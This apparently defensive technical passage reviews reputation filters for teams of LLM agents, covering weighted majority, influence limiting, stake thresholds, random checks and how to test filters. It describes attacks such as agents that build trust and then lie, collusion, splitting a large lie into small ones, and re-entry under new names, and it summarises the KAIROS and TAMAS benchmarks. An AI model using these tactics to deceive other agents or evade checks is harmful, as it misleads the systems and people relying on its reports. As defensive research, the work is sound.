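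MiniRep clearly did best in mathematics, but its lead was almost the same without an attack (7.5 points) as with one (7.6). It apparently won by choosing better answers in general, possibly because of its verifier. Under attack, MiniRep lost 4.8 points in mathematics, while the Beta score lost only 0.9. The attacks turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8.9% of the attacked tasks with MiniRep, compared with 5.8% with Beta. MiniRep still did better because it had many more right answers without an attack.

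Results on the other datasets were mixed. Without an attack, MiniRep did worse than the best alternative in programming and on the emotion labels with partial credit. It also combined emotion labels by a different rule from the other methods, so the emotion scores don't isolate the effect of reputation.

Zhang and colleagues report eight build-then-exploit conditions in detail, all on the programming tasks with seven agents from strong models and three from weak ones. The malicious agents behaved honestly for 30 tasks. After that, all of them attacked on every task in four conditions, and only a selected subset did in the other four. MiniRep beat the best alternative by 1 to 3 percentage points in five conditions, tied in two and lost by 3 points in one. Each condition had 100 tasks, so one point is one task.

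Some features of this comparison favour the alternatives. The researchers picked the best alternative separately for each condition, and they used MiniRep's own records to choose which agents would attack in the subset conditions. However, they had trained MiniRep's detectors on examples of these two kinds of attack. The detector can also flag at most three of ten answers, which matches the number of attackers in the tests. With five attackers, at least two of their answers would go unflagged on any task they all attacked.

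### A limit on the number of mistakes

The remedies so far work well only if their settings suit the attacker. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994), Littlestone and Warmuth give a method with a guarantee that holds however the senders behave, even if they plan their lies together. It works like this:

1. Every sender starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the receiver adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the largest total.
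3. When the correct answer is known, the receiver halves the weight of every sender that was wrong.

Correct answers never raise a sender's weight, so a sender that gives forty of them has no extra weight when it starts to lie. Suppose three malicious senders have perfect records and seven honest ones have each made two mistakes. The malicious senders' combined weight is 3 and the honest senders' is 1.75, so the first joint lie succeeds. That lie halves the malicious senders' weight to 1.5, and the honest senders win the next vote.

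The guarantee follows from comparing the total weight with that of the best sender. Suppose there are N senders. Whenever the receiver is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind wrong answers, and halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes by the receiver, the total is therefore at most N × (3/4)ᴹ. If the best sender has made m mistakes, its weight alone is (1/2)ᵐ, which can't be more than the total. Rearranging gives

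M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂N)

With ten senders, the best of which makes five mistakes, the receiver makes at most 20. This limit is the same over a hundred questions or a million, whichever sender turns out to be the best. Adding false identities at the start raises the limit only slowly. With 1,000 senders instead of ten, it is 36.

The guarantee weakens when even the best sender makes regular mistakes. If that sender gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, the receiver may get 128 wrong. If only the research agent can find a supplier's revenue, no other agent can outvote it, so the method offers no protection from its lies.

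Unequal stakes are a more serious problem because the method limits only the number of mistakes, however much money each one loses. A receiver that makes 19 mistakes about office paper and one about a large contract stays within a limit of 20 but loses a great deal of money. The method also works only if the receiver learns the correct answers. If it never does, the weights of lying senders don't fall, and the number of mistakes has no limit.

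### Tying possible damage to past contribution

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The Influence Limiter*, propose a method for recommender systems that limits the harm a rater can do according to how much it has helped before. Applied to messages, the method starts from a prediction, such as a 50% chance that a supplier's revenue fell. A sender with reputation R proposes a different probability, and the system moves its prediction a fraction R of the way towards the proposal, or all the way if R is 1 or more. Once the outcome is known, the system subtracts the error of the sender's proposal from the error of the earlier prediction, multiplies the difference by the fraction it moved, and adds the result to R.

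For example, suppose a sender with a reputation of 0.1 says there is a 90% chance that revenue fell. The system raises its estimate from 50% to 54%. If revenue did fall, the system's earlier estimate had a squared error of 0.25 and the sender's had 0.01, so the sender's reputation rises by 0.1 × 0.24, to 0.124. If revenue rose, the sender's squared error was 0.81, so its reputation falls by 0.1 × 0.56, to 0.044. In that case, the system's own squared error grew by 0.042, which is less than the 0.056 of reputation the sender lost.

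A false report never damages the prediction by more than the reputation its sender loses, and a helpful report improves the prediction by at least as much as the reputation its sender gains. Since reputation can't fall below zero, a sender's total damage can't exceed its total contribution by more than its starting reputation.

The research agent can still betray the receiver. If it starts at 0.1 and makes forty reports like the correct one above, its reputation reaches about 8, enough for 13 confident lies with full influence. But the harm from those lies can't exceed what the forty reports contributed by more than 0.1. A sender also earns nothing by repeating what the system already predicts, so it can't build a reputation by copying the majority.

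The designer has to make the starting reputation small, because an operator with a hundred identities gets a hundred of them. At a starting value of 0.001, those identities could do a combined net damage of only 0.1. But an honest newcomer making the same reports would need 33 of them to gain full influence, and until then the system would ignore much of what the newcomer knew.

The guarantee fails if the system measures error without considering the stakes, because a sender could then use the trust it earned from forty helpful reports about office paper to lie about a large contract. A designer could measure contributions and damage in money, and set the sender's influence on each decision to its past contribution divided by the possible loss. A sender that has contributed $800 would then have an influence of 0.8% on a decision that could lose $100,000. The receiver would be safe from large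 losses, but it would get almost no use from a trusted sender on the decisions that mattered most.

Feedback on a lie also needs to arrive before the sender tells the next one. If the outcomes of twenty reports come in together, the sender can lie in all twenty before its reputation falls, and a lie whose outcome never arrives doesn't lower its reputation at all.

### Stake limits and random checks

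Some reputation systems try to account for the stakes of each transaction when they score a sender. *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* describes one such system, PeerTrust, which distinguishes mission-critical transactions from less critical ones. This makes it harder to build a high score on trivial transactions, but a sender can still behave well in several critical ones and betray the receiver in the next.

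For the largest decisions, it is safer to require independent confirmation whatever the sender's score. The payment agent might act on the research agent's report alone for amounts up to $10,000 and need a second source above that. The second source would then stop a payment based on a false figure, even after 400 accurate ones, unless it was part of the attack or made the same error. The confirming agent should therefore run on a different model, belong to a different operator and obtain the figure itself. If it reads the research agent's report first, its agreement is much weaker evidence.

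A sender may try to stay under the limit by splitting a large lie into small ones. Eleven payments of $9,000 come to $99,000 without any single payment needing confirmation. The limit should therefore apply to the total that depends on one sender over a period, as well as to each payment. Confirmation adds little work if few decisions are large. If one message in a hundred exceeds the limit, the system repeats about 1% of the work.

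For messages below the limit, the system can check a random sample that senders can't predict, including messages from senders with excellent scores. In the earlier example of a sender weighing a lie against its future fees, a lie worth g fees stops being profitable when the chance of a check is at least (g − 1)/19.

| What the lie is worth | Share of messages to check |
|---|---|
| 2 fees | 5% |
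| 5 fees | 21% |
| 10 fees | 47% |
| 20 fees | 100% |

The system can therefore check low-stakes messages rarely and should check more often as the stakes rise. When the stakes reach 20 fees, it has to check every message, so that is a natural threshold for mandatory confirmation.

These rates are based on permanently excluding a sender after one failed check, which is harsh on honest senders. If the system checks 20% of messages, an honest sender that is right 98% of the time will fail a check about once every 250 messages. Allowing a few failures would protect honest senders, but it would also let dishonest senders gain from an occasional lie again, so the system would have to check more messages.

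An outsider who has taken over the research agent has no fees to lose, so a check helps only if it happens before the payment agent sends the money. With a 20% chance of a check, a single lie would get through 80% of the time. A designer who expects takeovers should therefore base the limit for mandatory confirmation on how much the receiver can afford to lose.

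## Testing a filter before relying on it

A penalty factor, a check rate and a limit for mandatory confirmation may each seem sensible but work badly together, or fail with the particular models a system uses. A designer can find these problems in advance by running the filter on tasks with known answers while some of the senders lie.

### Deciding what counts as harm

The designer should begin by listing the decisions that depend on messages and estimating how much harm a false message could do in each. Ranking filters by accuracy alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that, over 100 payments, one filter leads to two errors, one of them for $50,000, and another leads to five errors of $100 each. The first filter is more accurate but loses about a hundred times as much money.

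It also helps to set the pass mark before the first run, because once the results are in, it is easy to find a standard that they meet. For example, the designer might require that no run lose more than $20,000 and that the filter withhold at most 2% of honest senders' true messages.

The tasks used to choose a filter's settings shouldn't also be used to judge it. Li and colleagues chose DynaTrust's settings by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best. If a search like this uses the test tasks, the filter will score somewhat better on them than it would on new tasks.

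### What to compare the filter with

Four comparisons help to show whether reputation is worth having:

- With no filter, the receiver reads everything. This gives the damage that the filter is supposed to reduce.
- With equal votes, every sender counts the same. A plain majority sometimes beats a system with scores, as it did on Ebrahimi and colleagues' arithmetic problems.
- The best single agent answers alone. The designer should pick it on earlier tasks, not on the test tasks.
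- A content check without reputation uses the same verifier and prompts but keeps no record of senders.

The last comparison matters most because many reputation systems also inspect each message, and that inspection may explain their results. Removing only the trust updates from DynaTrust lowered its score from 92% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't isolate the benefit of MiniRep's learned feedback, which would require a matched test with the feedback removed.

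An easy extra test is to shuffle the scores among the senders. If the system does equally well when each sender has another sender's score, the scores aren't helping.

### The runs, in order

Each run adds one difficulty, so that a failure is easy to explain.

1. Every sender is honest but makes mistakes at a realistic rate. Some senders should be newcomers, and one should have an unlucky spell. This run gives the cost of the filter when nobody is attacking.
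2. Some senders always lie. A filter that fails here isn't ready for the later runs.
3. Some senders are honest for a while and then lie every time. The designer chooses the length of the honest period at random, from a few messages to several hundred.
4. Some senders alternate between true and false messages, in several different proportions.
5. Some senders lie only when the stakes are high.
6. Senders return under new names after the filter blocks them.
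7. The attacker knows the filter's rules and adjusts to them.

The random length in the third run matters because some filters, such as the plain Beta score, let through more lies after a longer honest period. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks of this kind always began after task 30, so the results are weak evidence of how a filter would handle a sender that waits much longer.

In the sixth run, the designer should add up the harm by operator instead of by name, because an operator that tells one lie under each of fifty names looks harmless if the test counts lies per name.

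For the last run, the attacker should have the filter's code, its thresholds and the rate of random checks, but not the list of messages the system will check. It can then try many plans on a copy of the system, varying how long it stays honest, how often it lies and how much money must be at stake before it lies. The designer then runs the most damaging plan on fresh tasks. A language model can search for plans if it sees the result of each attempt. The designer should report how many attempts the attacker had, since a filter that withstands ten attempts may still fail if the attacker has a thousand.

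If any part of the filter learned from examples of attacks, the test should include kinds of attack that weren't among them. Zhang and colleagues trained MiniRep's detectors on five kinds of attack and held out two. In one of these, a malicious agent changed one arithmetic operation in an honest answer, and in the other it changed one boundary value. MiniRep's accuracy in mathematics was 61.0% and 62.4% on these two, compared with 62.1% on the other five, so its accuracy didn't depend much on training on the same kind of attack.

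### Measuring harm and side effects

The invented log below covers two senders under a Beta score with a penalty factor of 2 and a threshold of 0.7. Sender A is strategic and starts with eight good messages, while Sender B is honest and starts with four. The system checks every message immediately, including those it blocks. The payment agent loses the whole amount if it acts on a false message.

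| Task | Sender | Score before | Message | Amount | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | True | $200 | Accept |
| 2 | B | 0.83 | False, by mistake | $300 | Accept |
| 3 | A | 0.91 | Lie | $1,000 | Accept |
| 4 | B | 0.63 | True | $200 | Block |
| 5 | A | 0.77 | Lie | $9,000 | Accept |
| 6 | B | 0.67 | True | $400 | Block |
| 7 | A | 0.67 | Lie | $5,000 | Block |
| 8 | B | 0.70 | True | $300 | Accept |

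Four of the measures come straight from this log:

| Measure | What to count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lies accepted | The strategic sender's false messages that reach the receiver | 2 |
| Harm before exclusion | The money lost to those lies | $10,000 |
| False exclusions | Honest senders that the filter blocks, and the true messages it withholds | 1 sender, 2 messages |
| Time to recover | Messages an honest sender has to send before the filter accepts it again | 2 |

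Measuring the accuracy lost on clean tasks requires a separate run in which A is honest too. Without a filter, the receiver gets seven of the eight tasks right and misses only the one where B made a mistake. With the filter, it doesn't receive B's messages on tasks 4 and 6. If it gets one of those two right by itself, it scores six out of eight, and the filter has lowered its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

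The test should copy the real system's delays. If the marks in this log had arrived only after task 8, the filter would have accepted all three lies, for a loss of $15,000. It would also never have blocked B, so there would have been no false exclusions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured where in the process each method stopped a corrupted answer. In mathematics, at least one corrupted answer got into the final vote on 51% of attacked tasks with MiniRep and 31% with the Beta score. When that happened, the group's answer matched a corrupted one 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with Beta. Multiplying the two rates suggests that this kind of failure occurred on about 13% of attacked tasks with either method, but the estimate is rough because the rates are averages over many conditions.

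A group of agents can score well even when its filter misses most attacks. On programming tasks with the two unfamiliar attacks, MiniRep's detector flagged only about 10% of the corrupted programs and about 5% of the others, yet the group solved about 78% of the tasks. A designer who needs to know which sender to remove should therefore measure detection separately from the final score.

### How many tasks are enough?

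Small tests leave a lot of room for chance. If a filter succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. For the difference between two filters, each with its own 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5.7 points. A gap of less than about 11 points could then be luck.

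Running both filters on the same tasks removes much of this noise, because some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both. Only the tasks on which the filters differ say anything about which is better. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Filter B right | Filter B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A right | 75 | 9 |
| Filter A wrong | 1 | 15 |

On the same set of tasks, filter A is right on 84 and filter B on 76. They differ on ten tasks, and A is right on nine of those. If the filters were equally good, each of the ten would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. If each filter had been tested on a separate set of tasks, a gap this large or larger would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

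Even with pairing, a difference of 3 points on 100 tasks could easily be chance. In the most favourable case, the filters differ on only three tasks and A wins all three, but if they were equally good, one or the other would still win all three a quarter of the time. MiniRep's wins of 1 to 3 points against build-then-exploit attacks are therefore weak evidence that it is better, even though every method worked from the same answers. Zhang and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, and they point out that their 112 conditions aren't independent samples because all of them reuse the same 100 tasks. Their lead of about 11 points in mathematics, with seven agents from strong models and three from weak ones, is much more convincing.

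The designer would need roughly 1,400 tasks per filter for a 3-point gap to fall outside the 95% margin if each filter is tested on a separate set of tasks. If both filters are tested on the same tasks, about 420 would be enough, provided their results differ on a tenth of them.

Counting messages can also make a test look bigger than it is. A run of 100 messages in which one sender turns bad tests only one betrayal, so DynaTrust's 100-turn case study gives only one measurement of how long the system takes to isolate an attacker. Measuring rare losses takes even more runs. If fifty senders each try one high-stakes lie and the filter stops them all, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, which may be too high if each failure costs $100,000.

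### Two recent benchmarks

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, test how a model's history with its peers affects its answers. Their benchmark, KAIROS, has 3,000 test questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers each question alone.
2. The researchers write an invented history of earlier quiz rounds, in which the peers agreed with the model 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.
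3. The model sees this history and the question again, now with the peers' answers. Each peer repeats the model's own answer, gives the most tempting wrong alternative, or gives an answer that should be easier to judge. This last answer is an implausible one if the model was right, and the correct one if the model was wrong.

Song and colleagues define a model's resistance as the share of its right answers that it keeps among peers, and its utility as the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. These two rates, together with the model's accuracy when working alone, determine its accuracy among peers. If a model is right 65% of the time alone, keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, its accuracy among peers is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2, or 59%.

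The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B.

| What the peers answered | Measure | Peers had never agreed with the model | Peers had always agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own right answer | Resistance | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| A tempting wrong answer | Resistance | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| An implausible wrong answer | Resistance | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| The right answer, after the model was wrong | Utility | 67.1% | 72.5% |

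A friendly history made the model much easier to mislead but only slightly easier to correct. With a perfect history, even an implausible wrong answer swayed the model about half the time. A sender can create such a history just by agreeing with the receiver, so these results are useful evidence about build-then-exploit attacks.

KAIROS is weaker evidence on whether models can use a good record. Its histories record whether peers agreed with the model, which isn't the same as being right. The researchers also chose the peers' current answers without regard to the history, so the history contained no information about who was right this time. By design, each peer was right only about a third of the time. Song and colleagues report that models lose more right answers than they gain, but we would expect that of any model that is usually right and listens to peers like these.

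They also tried to remove the weakness through training. The best method, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, reached an average accuracy of 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers. Slides for a later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, describe this kind of training as achieving both high accuracy and robustness, but accuracy still fell by about 5 points when peers joined in.

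Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, test live teams of agents that use tools. Each team has four agents with different jobs in education, law, finance, healthcare or news. There are 100 harmless tasks and 300 attacks, which fall into six types:

- a malicious instruction in the user's request
- a request that falsely claims to come from somebody in authority
- a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent retrieves
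- one agent that sabotages the work
- several agents that collude
- two agents with similar jobs that contradict each other on purpose

The researchers ran the tasks on ten models, with a coordinator, with agents taking turns in a fixed order, and with agents handing work to one another as they saw fit. They also propose a score that combines safety with success on ordinary tasks, so a team can't score well by refusing everything. They conclude that these systems are highly vulnerable.

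TAMAS can't test a reputation filter as it stands, because each attack belongs to a single task and no sender has time to build a record. A designer could adapt it by first running the 20 harmless tasks for one field and then compromising an agent that had done well on them. With 50 attacks of each type, a measured success rate of 80% would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

### What the published tests can show

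The table compares these benchmarks with tests from earlier sections.

| Test | Does the attacker adapt? | Do stakes vary? | Do agents exchange messages? | Identities and clone groups | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MiniRep | Partly: it switches after task 30, and some attacks use MiniRep's records | No | No, the system replays stored answers | The filter knows both | Seven, including Qwen-Max and Kimi (2026 paper) |
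| Li and colleagues, DynaTrust | No, it waits for a trigger | No | Yes | Known identities, one model per team | GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash (2023–2025) |
| Abedini and colleagues | Partly: it knows the practice questions | No | Yes | Known identities | GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 235B and others (2025–2026) |
| *Epistemic Context Learning* | No, the researchers reverse the peers' reliability | No | No, the receiver reads prepared answers | Known identities | Qwen 2.5 3B to Gemini 3 Flash (2024–2025) |
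| *To trust or not to trust* | No, it attacks persistently | No | Yes | Known identities | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o (2024) |
| Song and colleagues, KAIROS | No, peers follow a script | No | No, the history is invented | Known identities | Qwen2.5, Llama 3 (2024) |
| Kavathekar and colleagues, TAMAS | No, each task has a fixed attack | No | Yes | Known roles, no records | Ten (2025 or earlier) |
| Lei and colleagues' market | Sellers choose freely | No | Yes | Sellers can re-enter, all on one model | GPT-4o (2024) |

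Replaying stored answers takes little compute and makes comparisons fair, because every filter receives exactly the same messages. But it leaves out persuasion, so the test may overstate how much vote weights protect against abuse. A designer could use replay to narrow down the filters and then test the best two or three with live agents.

Live tests include persuasion, but every run goes differently, so they need more repetitions. They also test a group only against the attack the researchers wrote, which may be much weaker than one a determined attacker would find. None of the attackers in the table searched for the best plan against the filter it faced.

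Inventing a sender's history gives researchers exact control over its record, so the method is well suited to measuring how far a receiver relies on that record. It can't show how much effort a sender would need to earn the record, or whether the filter would have caught the sender while it was doing so. Lei and colleagues' market comes closest to showing what senders do when nobody tells them to cheat, though it couldn't show whether a bad score deters them.

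None of these tests varied how much harm a false message did, so a single high-stakes lie from a trusted sender remains largely untested. Re-entry appears only in the market, where no filter was used against it.

Many of the models are also well behind those now in use. Newer ones may resist bad peers better, or may follow a misleading trust label more readily, as GPT-OSS 120B seemed to do. A designer should run the tests on the models the system will use, and repeat them whenever an operator replaces one, because the new model starts with the old one's score.
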